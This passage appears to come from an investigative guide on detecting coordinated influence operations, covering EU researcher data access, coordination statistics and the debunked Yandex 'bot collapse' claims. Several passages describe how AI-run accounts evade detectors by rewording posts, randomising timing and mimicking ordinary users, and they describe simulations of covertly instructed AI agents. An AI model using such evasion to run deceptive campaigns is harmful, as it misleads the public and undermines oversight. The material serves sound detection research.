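Platforms once shared much more data. In 2013 a Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, launched a Facebook app that collected data from its users and also from their friends, most of whom had never agreed to it. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica later used the data for political advertising. In a policy brief for Global Partners Digital, Del Campo describes how companies then restricted their APIs, which were arguably the only way for outsiders to get platform data in real time.

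Twitter stayed unusually open until 2023, when its new owner, Elon Musk, ended the free API access that Antibot4Navalny's tools relied on. Reddit began charging for heavy API use the same year. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive Jason Baumgartner had started in 2015, which researchers used to search years of Reddit posts. Reddit later let its moderators use Pushshift again, but not the public.

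In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, less than three months before the US presidential election. CrowdTangle was a dashboard that showed, in near real time, which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and academics could use it without knowing how to program.

Privacy only partly explains these closures. Pierri and colleagues point out that platforms have also restricted access to stop AI companies from training models on their data without permission. A company that sells its users' posts to AI developers has a reason to stop giving them to anyone else, including outside investigators who had no part in that dispute.

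Twitter also used to release archives of the operations it removed, with each account's full posting history. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) analysed 43 of these operations, which Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. The company, now called X, no longer provides the archives and has removed the label that showed which app had sent a post, so nobody outside the company could repeat the analysis on a current operation.

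### What each platform offers now

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply for access, but most commercial newsrooms cannot. TikTok offers a Research API to non-commercial researchers it approves. YouTube has a free API with a daily quota, and a separate programme gives university researchers larger quotas.

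X still sells API access, but it has promised eligible researchers free access under a plan it must carry out by about January 2027. Reddit considers requests from non-commercial researchers and charges heavier users.

Telegram and Bluesky are much more open. Anyone can read a public Telegram channel and use the company's free API to download its messages, but only members can read private groups. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so anyone can receive its public posts in real time without applying or paying. This helps explain why small groups such as the dTeam can do useful work there.

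These two services, however, are open by choice. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, counted 25 such services in autumn 2025, and Reddit, Telegram and Bluesky were not among them. If Bluesky closed its data stream, researchers could not use the Act to reopen it. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) criticises this gap because extremist dynamics often thrive on small platforms.

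### Public data under Article 40(12)

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the Act has required the largest platforms to give eligible researchers access to the data that is publicly visible on their sites. Researchers need the law to collect public posts in bulk, though not to read them individually.

Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the European Commission, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep personal data secure. They must also explain why their research needs the data and the time period they request.

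The research has to contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to elections and civic debate, so most work on influence operations should qualify. The platform must then provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

If the platform refuses or never answers, the researcher can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces this part of the law. The Commission uses complaints to look for a pattern of breaches and will not rule on an individual refusal. A pattern may lead to a fine years later, but that does little for the researcher whose application failed.

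Unaffiliated volunteers qualify under the Commission's reading of Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that a platform may not reject applicants solely because they lack an institution. Researchers outside the EU also qualify if their work concerns risks inside it. A team in South Carolina could request data on a campaign aimed at German voters, but not for a study only of Thai politics.

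Anonymous volunteers will probably still struggle to get data. Antibot4Navalny's members hide their identities for good reason, and it is hard to see how they could disclose their funding and show that they store data securely without identifying themselves to X, the company whose failures they expose.

X rejects about three quarters of data-access applications and TikTok approves about three quarters, according to notes on snurb.info, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns. The comparison is rough because platforms now report their own totals to the EU, while a separate tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin relies on researchers who choose to report their outcomes. A high approval rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the data that follow. For example, the Commission has provisionally found TikTok's public-data access inadequate.

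### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) goes further and covers data that only the platform holds. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs, moderation records and recommendation metrics as examples. An exposure log records which users were shown a post, so it could settle questions about reach that public counters can't.

The conditions are stricter, as applicants must belong to a research organisation as EU copyright law defines it, which covers universities and some non-profits whose main purpose is research. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A volunteer without an institution cannot apply alone, though a university could lead a project that started from a volunteer's findings. The rules do allow personal data to be transferred outside the EU, and *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a guide to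 the process, addresses researchers worldwide.

The procedure has several stages:

1. The researcher works out which data to request. Platforms should publish catalogues of what they hold, but the catalogues need not be complete.
2. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in the country where the research organisation is based or to the one where the platform has its EU headquarters. The first can give an initial opinion, but the second always decides.
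3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to approve or reject the application, and can extend that period if it explains why.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets out how the researcher will get the data. The platform may have to transfer files, or it may let the researcher analyse them inside a secure system.
5. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create a serious security problem or expose confidential information. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.

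The platform and the researcher can also try mediation. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a platform may have to go to court if it thinks the researcher has no right to any data. Ireland matters because its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 15 of the 25 services counted by Mason Hayes & Curran, another Irish law firm, including those of Meta and TikTok.

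Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, so a researcher who applied on the day of the first post against German regional candidates in June 2026 could have waited until mid-October for a decision. That is more than a month after ISD published its findings from public posts. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) examined requests made through national regulators in 2024, before the full procedure existed, and argued that the delays were too long for an election year.

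The early record is discouraging. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that researchers made on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They applied through the Dutch regulator and heard from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026 that their application had failed five of the seven criteria. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so they knew the rules better than most applicants will.

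One refusal cannot show how strict the regulators are, and both sides are likely to make mistakes in a first attempt under new rules. But the process was also slow to produce data. On 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

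Demand may be much larger than the system can handle. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses. Mason Hayes & Curran report that 103 of the respondents planned to apply within a year and expected to submit 602 requests between them. These were plans made before anyone had seen a refusal, not a count of applications. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the real success rate from the portal alone, because it publishes an overview of every reasoned request but not of applications that never become one.

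Applicants face a harder problem at the first stage. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms want specific requests, while researchers cannot know what internal data exist. Its example is Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which TikTok's algorithm is said to have boosted one candidate with the help of a complex disinformation campaign. To request the right records, a researcher would need to know how TikTok logs a recommendation or a suspected fake account. Botero Arcila and colleagues note that the Commission's draft rules would have made platforms provide an overview of their data inventory. The final rules require only the catalogues, which are incomplete.

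Funding creates another circular problem. Pierri and colleagues observe that researchers often need data before they can win a grant, and need a grant before they can afford the work of applying for data. Large universities can get around this more easily than the small non-profits that find many of the operations.

### The case against X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first penalty under the Act. Of that, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data. The details emerged on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision, presenting it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling examined what the decision revealed about data access. Both have a stake in the matter, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which X has refused data, and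 Seiling coordinates a project that campaigns for better access. But much of what they report comes from X's internal records.

For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. That is the only monthly rate left visible in the published copy, so it may be unusually low. X often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It sometimes kept applicants waiting for over a month but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

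X also read the law narrowly. Suppose an American researcher wanted to collect posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to see how influence operations target each one. X could have rejected the application because the researcher was outside the EU, because the study concerned what users did on X rather than how X was designed, and because some posts had no direct link to Europe. The Commission rejected all three arguments. It accepted that researchers may need evidence from elsewhere to understand a risk in the EU, which especially helps research on operations that move from country to country.

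Applicants X rejected could pay for the Pro tier. The Commission found that charging them, at least without a dedicated alternative, unlawfully restricted research. It also objected to X's quotas but did not find a breach in how long access lasted.

The finding on scraping could matter most to small groups. X's terms banned scraping, but the Commission held that a platform may not use a contract to stop eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. Researchers do not need prior permission, because waiting for it could cause the undue delay that the law forbids. X can still block a scraper that it detects, and the researcher would then have to contact the company and prove eligibility before continuing. The decision therefore gives researchers a defence against a breach-of-contract claim, but a block could still interrupt their data collection in the last week of a campaign.

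It is also the Commission's interpretation, and a court may disagree. X.AI Holdings, the parent company, appealed on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight arguments in case T-120/26. In the first three, the company disputes whether the Commission could hold it liable as the parent. It challenges the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) only in the seventh, calling it unlawfully broad. If the judges annulled the decision over liability or procedure, they might not rule on what the article requires, which would leave researchers who scrape about as uncertain as before.

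The appeal did not stop enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July that X would provide public data for free, screen applications faster and change its terms so they no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had reviewed the plan a month earlier. It found the proposed changes partially adequate but the audit arrangements insufficient, so it judged the whole plan insufficient.

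The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X has to take into account. X has six months to make the changes, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. The Board's objection matters because the audit is the main way to check whether X has kept its promises. X could rewrite its terms quickly, but hiring enough people to review applications properly would take longer and be harder to verify from outside. Until the changes are in place, investigators would be unwise to plan projects around free data from X.

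### Meta and TikTok

The Commission has similar cases against TikTok and Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (European Commission, 24 October 2025) covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Researchers may have faced burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Incomplete data can be worse than none for work on influence operations, because a researcher who is missing half of a network's posts may conclude that the accounts never acted together.

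Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can answer, and each could eventually lead to a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue. More than a year later, the finding on Meta's data access for researchers was still unresolved (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Meta settled with the Commission on 30 November 2026, but the settlement concerned how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. TikTok settled a case in December 2025, but it concerned advertising transparency.

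The Commission is also still investigating Meta's lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time, as CrowdTangle let them do. It opened those proceedings in April 2024, before CrowdTangle closed. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked why such cases take so long, said platforms had not offered commitments strong enough to make binding. A settlement is possible, since AliExpress offered binding commitments on public data in 2025, but data from a shopping site is much less useful to investigators looking for influence operations.

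### The platforms' objections

Platforms have good reasons to be careful with data. Kogan was an academic, so a rule that gave access to anyone with a university post would not have prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A dataset of political posts can reveal the views of people who never expected a stranger to analyse their posts, and a university or small non-profit may store it less securely than the platform would. X cited data protection when it rejected researchers outside the EU.

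The Commission answered that X must ensure that transfers outside the EU comply with privacy law, and cannot simply turn those researchers away. Article 40 also requires applicants to show that they can protect personal data. This answer is reasonable for public posts. X was already selling them to anyone who paid $5,000 for the Pro tier, so it cannot easily argue that they are too sensitive for researchers. The privacy objection is stronger for exposure logs, which show what individuals have seen, and the secure systems under Article 40(4) make more sense for that data.

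Platforms can also argue that open APIs help the people whom investigators are trying to catch. Pote and colleagues found good evidence of this in Twitter's archives, where they identified 48 apps whose names began with "erased" followed by a string of digits. Accounts in 12 campaigns, linked to countries including Mexico and China, had used the apps, mostly to post original messages. The researchers think somebody rented out the apps as a service, but they could not confirm this because the apps are no longer accessible. Other operators gave their apps names almost identical to those of Twitter's own apps, such as "Twitter for I phone 0".

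This is a much stronger case for controlling who can post through an API than for restricting who can read through one, since a researcher who downloads posts doesn't need to publish any. Charging for access may deter poorly funded operators, but a state-funded campaign can pay more easily than volunteers can. Removing the app labels probably helped operators too, since Pote and colleagues got modestly but consistently better results when they added app use to an existing detection method.

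Some platforms have proposed testing researchers' hypotheses themselves instead of handing over data. This would protect users' privacy, but researchers would have to trust the company they are studying. Pierri and colleagues cite a collaboration between Meta and about two dozen academics during the 2020 US election. A later analysis argued that the research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm. One of Pierri's co-authors also worked on that analysis, so the two sources are not independent. However, the collaboration's official independent observer also concluded that research of this kind needs to be backed by regulation.

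The remaining objection the Act lets platforms raise is trade secrets, but its preamble says commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. The regulator can require a more secure form of access instead. How much this protects researchers will depend on the first few disputes, and a company with a large legal department can afford to contest every one.

### What no route supplies

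Investigators can get public posts in real time, but they cannot currently get non-public data quickly. Article 40(4) may eventually provide internal records. The most useful records for linking accounts are those of login addresses, devices and payments. A researcher could try to request them under Article 40(4), but the platform would very likely object that disclosure could weaken its security or expose its users.

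Posts that a platform has removed are also difficult to recover. When X suspends a network of accounts, their public pages disappear, and outsiders have only what someone saved beforehand. Twitter's old archives solved this problem for the operations it chose to disclose. Without such archives, when a platform removes an operation, it also removes most of the evidence outsiders need to check the company's account of it.

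Most research tools return only the posts that match a search. To run a keyword search, an investigator must already know what to look for, and the search misses much more when AI-run accounts vary their wording. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that researchers also need system-level data, which describe how a whole platform behaves over a period.

Other evidence, such as the prompts behind a fake article, never reaches a platform. Pierri and colleagues argue that large language models meet the criteria for coverage by the Digital Services Act and that regulators should close this gap in its coverage. Kunst and colleagues want rules like the Act's to give researchers platform data on cyborg propaganda. Even complete data from X would show only that thousands of real supporters had posted from their own phones. The instruction to post would be in the campaign's app, and Article 40 of the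 Act gives researchers no right to see it.

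## Linking accounts and avoiding false alarms

After collecting posts, investigators have to show that the accounts act together. Sharing the same article does not prove this, because thousands of strangers do that every day. Investigators must show that the accounts have more in common than strangers would, then rule out innocent explanations, such as the accounts belonging to a fan club or a party's volunteers. A mistake at either stage can lead them to call real people fake.

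### From traces to clusters

Most methods for detecting coordination follow the same steps:

1. Choose a trace that accounts leave, such as the links they share, the times at which they post, the wording of their posts or the images they upload.
2. Score how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace.
3. Work out how similar the pair would be by chance.
4. Keep only the pairs that are far more similar than that, and draw a line between the two accounts in each. Accounts with many lines between them form a cluster.
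5. Read the posts and profiles in each cluster by hand, looking for an innocent explanation.

Software cannot replace the last step, in which an investigator confirms that the accounts are fake. A cluster of campaign volunteers can look just like a cluster of fake accounts, so the investigator has to find separate evidence of false identity, such as a stolen photograph or a persona that changes nationality.

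Investigators also use their judgement when they set thresholds. In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) grouped posts about US elections by meaning, linking two posts if their similarity score was above 0.82 out of 1. A common formula gave a minimum cluster size of about 12 posts for their 2024 data. The researchers read the results, found that such small clusters made little sense, and raised the minimum to 60. For a much smaller set of posts from 2016, they lowered it from seven to five.

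These choices may well be sensible, but a researcher who sets thresholds after seeing the results can unintentionally pick the ones that produce the expected pattern. It is safer to set them on one part of the data and test them on another, or at least to report the results at other thresholds.

### How much overlap is suspicious?

Suppose that 10,000 links are in circulation, all equally popular, and that two accounts each share 20 of them. Each link from the first account has a 20 in 10,000 chance of being among the second account's links. The number they should have in common by chance is therefore:

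20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04

About one pair of strangers in 25 would share at least one link by chance. The probability of sharing eight is below one in 100 quadrillion, so luck is not a serious explanation when two accounts have that many in common.

Smaller overlaps are harder to interpret. About one in 1,400 pairs of unrelated accounts would have two or more links in common by chance. Since 10,000 accounts make nearly 50 million pairs, about 35,000 pairs would overlap that much by chance. An investigator who compares more pairs therefore needs a higher threshold.

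The same reasoning applies to timing. If two people each post 50 times at random moments in the same 16-hour day, they will post in the same minute 2.6 times on average, but in the same second only 0.04 times. Repeated posting in the same second is therefore much better evidence of a link between two accounts than repeated posting in the same minute.

Some links are more popular than others, which can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 links are the day's biggest stories, and that every account takes ten of its 20 links from those stories. Two strangers will now share about five links on average, and roughly one pair in 80 will share eight or more. That much overlap was almost impossible by chance when all links were equally popular, but it would now occur in about 600,000 pairs of strangers.

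The usual remedy is to give popular links less weight. One common weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. In this example, 5,000 of 10,000 accounts share each big story, so its weight is ln(2), or about 0.7. Only about ten accounts share each of the other links, so their weight is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Two accounts with eight big stories in common would therefore score about 5.5, compared with about 55 for eight obscure links. Investigators usually also adjust the score for how much each account posts, because very active accounts would otherwise look similar to every other account.

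Weighting does not solve the whole problem, because an obscure link can have a small, innocent audience. For example, parents at one school may all share its newsletter. It is fairer to compare accounts with others that have the same interests, language and time zone. One way is to shuffle the links among a community's accounts by computer thousands of times, without changing how many links each account shares or how often each link appears. If the shuffled data rarely contain an overlap as large as the real one, the community's general interests probably don't explain the real overlap.

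### What AI rewording changes

Investigators can measure copied text with the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two posts combined. Identical posts score 1. "Sanctions are ruining German industry" and "Our factories are closing because of Brussels" make much the same complaint but share only the word "are", so they score 1/11, or 0.09. A search for copied wording would therefore miss most posts that a language model has reworded.

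Researchers can compare meaning instead. Software converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method catches reworded posts, but it also catches posts by people who simply share an opinion or have seen the same news. One of Cho and Yoon's clusters contained 1,372 posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, with an average Jaccard score of 0.20. Nobody needed to coordinate those posts, since the endorsement was big news that night. Comparing meaning is therefore most useful for choosing which accounts to check for other traces.

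The traces most likely to survive are those an operation needs to achieve its aim. Accounts meant to send people to a fake news site have to link to it, however much their wording varies, and operators who want fact-checkers' attention have to tag or email them. Operators may also reuse image files, create accounts in batches and work office hours, as those behind Operation Overload did.

Operators can randomise posting times with a few lines of code, so timing will probably become less useful as evidence that accounts are connected. Links and targets are harder to give up, but an operation that only wants to make a group of people seem widely hated may not need links.

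*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run accounts can write in different voices and join a conversation at different moments while still promoting the same story. Each post and account might look ordinary, so investigators would have to study the group's behaviour over time. Tools that estimate whether AI wrote a text do not solve this problem, because many honest people use AI to write and the tools cannot show who is working together. Cyborg propaganda is harder still to detect, since even careful inspection of the profiles would find nothing false.

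### Tests of newer methods

If wording is becoming less useful, investigators could look at how accounts behave instead. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, tested this on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They used each user's history to estimate a "behavioural policy", which is how likely the user is to start a thread, comment, reply or wait, depending on what has just happened. They then trained software to tell the policies of those 99 accounts from everyone else's.

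The best version achieved a median macro-F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a method that used the text of the posts. An F1 score combines the share of trolls that the software finds with the share of flagged accounts that are trolls. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for ordinary users. Ordinary users made up more than 99% of the sample, so their score was probably close to 100%, which would put the score for trolls at about 90%. That is still very good, and would mean, for example, missing about ten of the 99 trolls and wrongly flagging about ten of nearly 12,000 ordinary users.

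Behaviour was especially useful when there was little data. After only three actions per account, the simplest behavioural method scored 91.4% and the text method 74.2%. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers more often replied to other people. Trolls were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute. When the researchers replaced half of the recorded actions with random ones, the behavioural methods still scored above 80%.

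But 18 of the 99 trolls behaved much more like ordinary users than the others did. Operators could presumably instruct an AI agent to do the same by replying more often and starting fewer threads. All 99 accounts came from one operation that Reddit had already caught, so the experiment shows that software can recognise the Internet Research Agency's habits, but not that it would recognise a new operation.

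*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) used a graph neural network, an AI model that classifies each account partly by its connections to other accounts, such as replies and reposts. The system reached average F1 scores of 96.4% on a Russian campaign on Reddit and 97.9% on campaigns from five countries on X. On Reddit, it scored 3.7% higher than an earlier method that used simpler counts of interactions.

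It also predicted whom the trolls would contact next, with an average AUC of 96.6%. This means that, given one connection that later appears and one that doesn't, the model ranks the real one higher 96.6% of the time. A platform could use such forecasts to find the people an operation is likely to reach next.

An outside investigator would find this system harder to use than the scores suggest. The researchers built the Reddit network by starting with known trolls and adding the accounts that had interacted with them, but investigators don't have a list of known trolls when they begin. The X archives contained only the trolls' own posts, so an ordinary user appeared in the network only if a troll had replied to, mentioned or retweeted that person. The high score on X may therefore partly reflect how Twitter compiled the archives.

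Both experiments used data that almost entirely predate generative AI. The posts Schneider and colleagues studied are from 2015 to 2018, as are the Reddit posts in *ALETHEIA*, and the X archives end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Behaviour and connections may plausibly remain useful against AI-run accounts, but these scores cannot confirm it. Newer test data are scarce, partly because X no longer releases such archives.

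Cho and Yoon compared 1,063 posts from about seven hours around a presidential debate in September 2016 with 132,923 posts from the same hours around a debate in September 2024. The average Jaccard score within clusters fell from 0.99 to 0.27, and retweets fell from 40% of posts to almost none. The researchers consider this consistent with generative AI but stress that they have not confirmed AI as the cause.

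The comparison is weaker than it looks. All the 2016 posts came from known Russian trolls, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection of tweets about the election. Most of the 2024 posts were presumably written by real people, who rarely write identical sentences. Many of the identical posts in 2016 were also retweets, which may be missing from the 2024 data because of how another team collected it.

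The timing results have a similar problem and provide almost no evidence about coordination. Cho and Yoon found that 91% of the 2016 posts appeared at the same time as another post, compared with 8.3% of a random sample from 2024. But the 2024 sample kept only one post in 125, so if two accounts had posted together, it would rarely have included both posts. The 2016 posts appeared at only 334 different times over about 430 minutes, which suggests that the data recorded the minute and not the second. If so, about 92% of those posts would have coincided with another by chance.

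Simulation could help with the shortage of test data. *IO Factory* creates an artificial social network with up to 100,000 AI-controlled agents. Some play ordinary users, and others run the campaign's accounts on private instructions from a hidden manager. Olejnik and colleagues compare each run with one that has no campaign to measure how far the simulated users' beliefs move. They did not set out to measure detection, but they record every actor's role and actions, so another team could test a detector on the simulated posts and know exactly which accounts were working together. The main weakness is that the "ordinary users" are also language models, so a detector that works on them may fail on people.

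### Why most flagged accounts can be real

A test that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags when the base rate, the share of all accounts that are fake, is low. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts are fake, and a test catches 95% of the fakes but also wrongly flags 5% of real users. It would flag 950 fake accounts and 4,950 real ones.

| | Fake accounts | Real users | Total |
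|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flagged accounts, or 16%, are fake. The rest belong to real people. Someone who treated every flagged account as fake would also report that 5.9% of all the accounts were fake, almost six times the true figure.

More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fakes that the test catches and *f* the share of real users it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that are fake is:

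*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

One way to improve the result is to reduce *f*. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real users, there would be 99 false alarms and 91% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Another way is to apply a second, equally accurate test to the 5,900 flagged accounts. That would leave about 900 fakes and 250 real users, so 78% would be fake. The second method works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A retired person who posts about politics all day, for example, might fail both a test of posting volume and a test of posting speed.

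The other way is to start with a group in which fakes are common. If half the accounts are fake, the original test is right about 95% of those it flags. This helps explain why volunteers who know one network well can do better than software that scans a whole platform. They begin with accounts that have already promoted a known fake, so their base rate is much higher. But nobody knows the exact base rate for a whole platform, so any claim about the total number of bots depends on an assumption about that rate.

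### The bots that Ukraine supposedly silenced

In October 2026 many people made the opposite mistake and thought they had seen bots disappear. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in total, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

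The chart people cited most often came from Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites. It showed that Yandex's automated traffic had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak by 11 October. But the chart counted any program that requests web pages as a "bot", and most of Yandex's were crawlers, which index pages for its search engine and stopped when the data centres lost power or burned. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that the figures covered verified operators' automated visits to websites, not accounts on X or Facebook. Even Cloudflare could hardly count fake accounts, because they imitate people and the company sees only the services that use its products.

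The claim became more specific as it spread, without any new evidence. One version, viewed 674,000 times, paired Reform UK's logo and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed with the Cloudflare chart, which contained no data about the party. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart, with no platform or source named, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%. He wrote that the fall would be telling "if confirmed", but the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse.

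Other news outlets and officials made similar claims. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) told Ukrainian readers that the strikes had sharply reduced the work of bots that spread disinformation. President Zelensky said it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms. *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that Tomasz Siemoniak, the Polish minister who coordinates the security services, cited exclusive information about a "radical decline" in Russian bot activity. Nobody published the data behind Siemoniak's statement.

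Outside investigators checked the claim within days. Graphika already had lists of accounts in AfD-related communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 of these accounts published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts the Sunday before. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a 4% drop was not unusual.

Graphika has a commercial interest in the analysis, which its founder wrote and which appeared on a page inviting readers to book a demonstration of the company's product. Nobody could repeat the count without Graphika's list of accounts. The figures are good evidence against a collapse of 56%, but if 3% of the accounts had been Russian bots and had all gone silent, the drop would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation.

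Other organisations reached similar conclusions. NASK, a Polish state research institute, found no significant fall in activity by disinformation accounts between 30 September and 11 October. This evidence is particularly useful because it contradicted a Polish government minister. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency.

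Roman Osadchuk of LetsData saw a moderate dip in posts and comments over the weekend, but among real users as well as bots. He told Fornusek that this was probably a coincidence, and that nobody could reliably graph combined bot activity across several platforms without their internal data.

Some evidence supports a narrower claim. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, studied 26 topics in Ukrainian online discussion from 6 to 12 October. It found that messages from suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram fell by 83.6% on 8 October and 42.6% on 12 October, according to *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, published by the Ukrainian news site Texty. A month later, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* that another Ukrainian group, CAT-UA, had found that pro-Kremlin messages fell on three of five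 topics on 8 and 11 October.

The 83.6% fall in activity came on a Thursday, which makes a weekend lull an unlikely explanation. But the Center's study covered only one week, so it cannot show how much activity normally varies, and the Ukrainian government had an interest in showing that its strikes worked. Activity was back above its earlier level by 10 or 11 October. The two studies also give different dates for the second fall.

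Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. Some operators there may have relied on Yandex's services, but so did millions of ordinary Russians, and the declines may just reflect their trouble getting online. A short disruption to some networks aimed at Ukrainians is therefore plausible. The viral posts went much further, claiming that political movements in Germany, the United States and Britain had depended on Russian accounts. If enough people had believed that claim, they would have dismissed many real voters as bots.

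### Checking a claim about bots

Readers can check many such claims without special tools by asking a few questions:

- What exactly did somebody count? "Bots" can be web crawlers, automated accounts or people who are paid to post. A chart of web requests cannot show what any of the others did.
- Which platform, dates and accounts do the numbers cover? If a chart doesn't name its source, nobody can tell whether it is real.
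- Is the last day complete? i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026) reports that people pointed to a drop in phrases such as "Free Palestine" on X, but researchers found that some of the graphs included an unfinished day. At noon, an ordinary day's total will look as if it has fallen by about half.
- How much does the number usually change? Sundays should be compared with several earlier Sundays, not with Friday.
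- Did accounts that nobody suspects change in the same way? If they did, a holiday, a power cut or a big football match may be the explanation.
- How many real people would the method flag by mistake? A claim of "95% accuracy" is not enough to answer this without the false-alarm rate and the base rate.
- Could another investigator repeat the work? A published method and list of accounts make this possible, though sometimes there are good privacy reasons to share the list only with other researchers.

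It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would make the claim believable. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a newsletter's tracker of the Yandex story, did this with a four-step scale. It rated the claim "low" on 12 October, when no data showed a fall in social media bot activity. The rating would rise to "mixed" if independent data on posts showed a drop, "credible" if researchers tied the drop to the strikes, and "confirmed" if platforms linked named operations to Yandex. The later Ukrainian studies arguably justify "mixed" for networks aimed at Ukraine, but the rating should still be "low" for supporters of the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK.

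## Showing that AI was used and who is responsible

After linking a group of accounts, investigators often also want to claim that AI made the content and that a particular government or company is behind it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A banner full of garbled letters suggests that somebody used an image generator, but it doesn't identify who is responsible, because millions of people use the same generators. A leaked contract could name a campaign's client without showing that AI was used, since staff might have written every post by hand.

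### Six kinds of evidence for AI use

The table lists evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, but a clear watermark in a long text can be stronger evidence than an ambiguous fragment of a prompt.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company confirms it | Which customer asked for the content, and in what words | The company sees only the models it hosts, and outsiders cannot check its records |
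| A leaked prompt or chatbot reply | That a model wrote this text, and perhaps what the operators wanted | Somebody could copy or plant it, and it covers one item |
| A watermark or provenance record | That a particular tool made or edited the file | Many tools add neither, and both can disappear |
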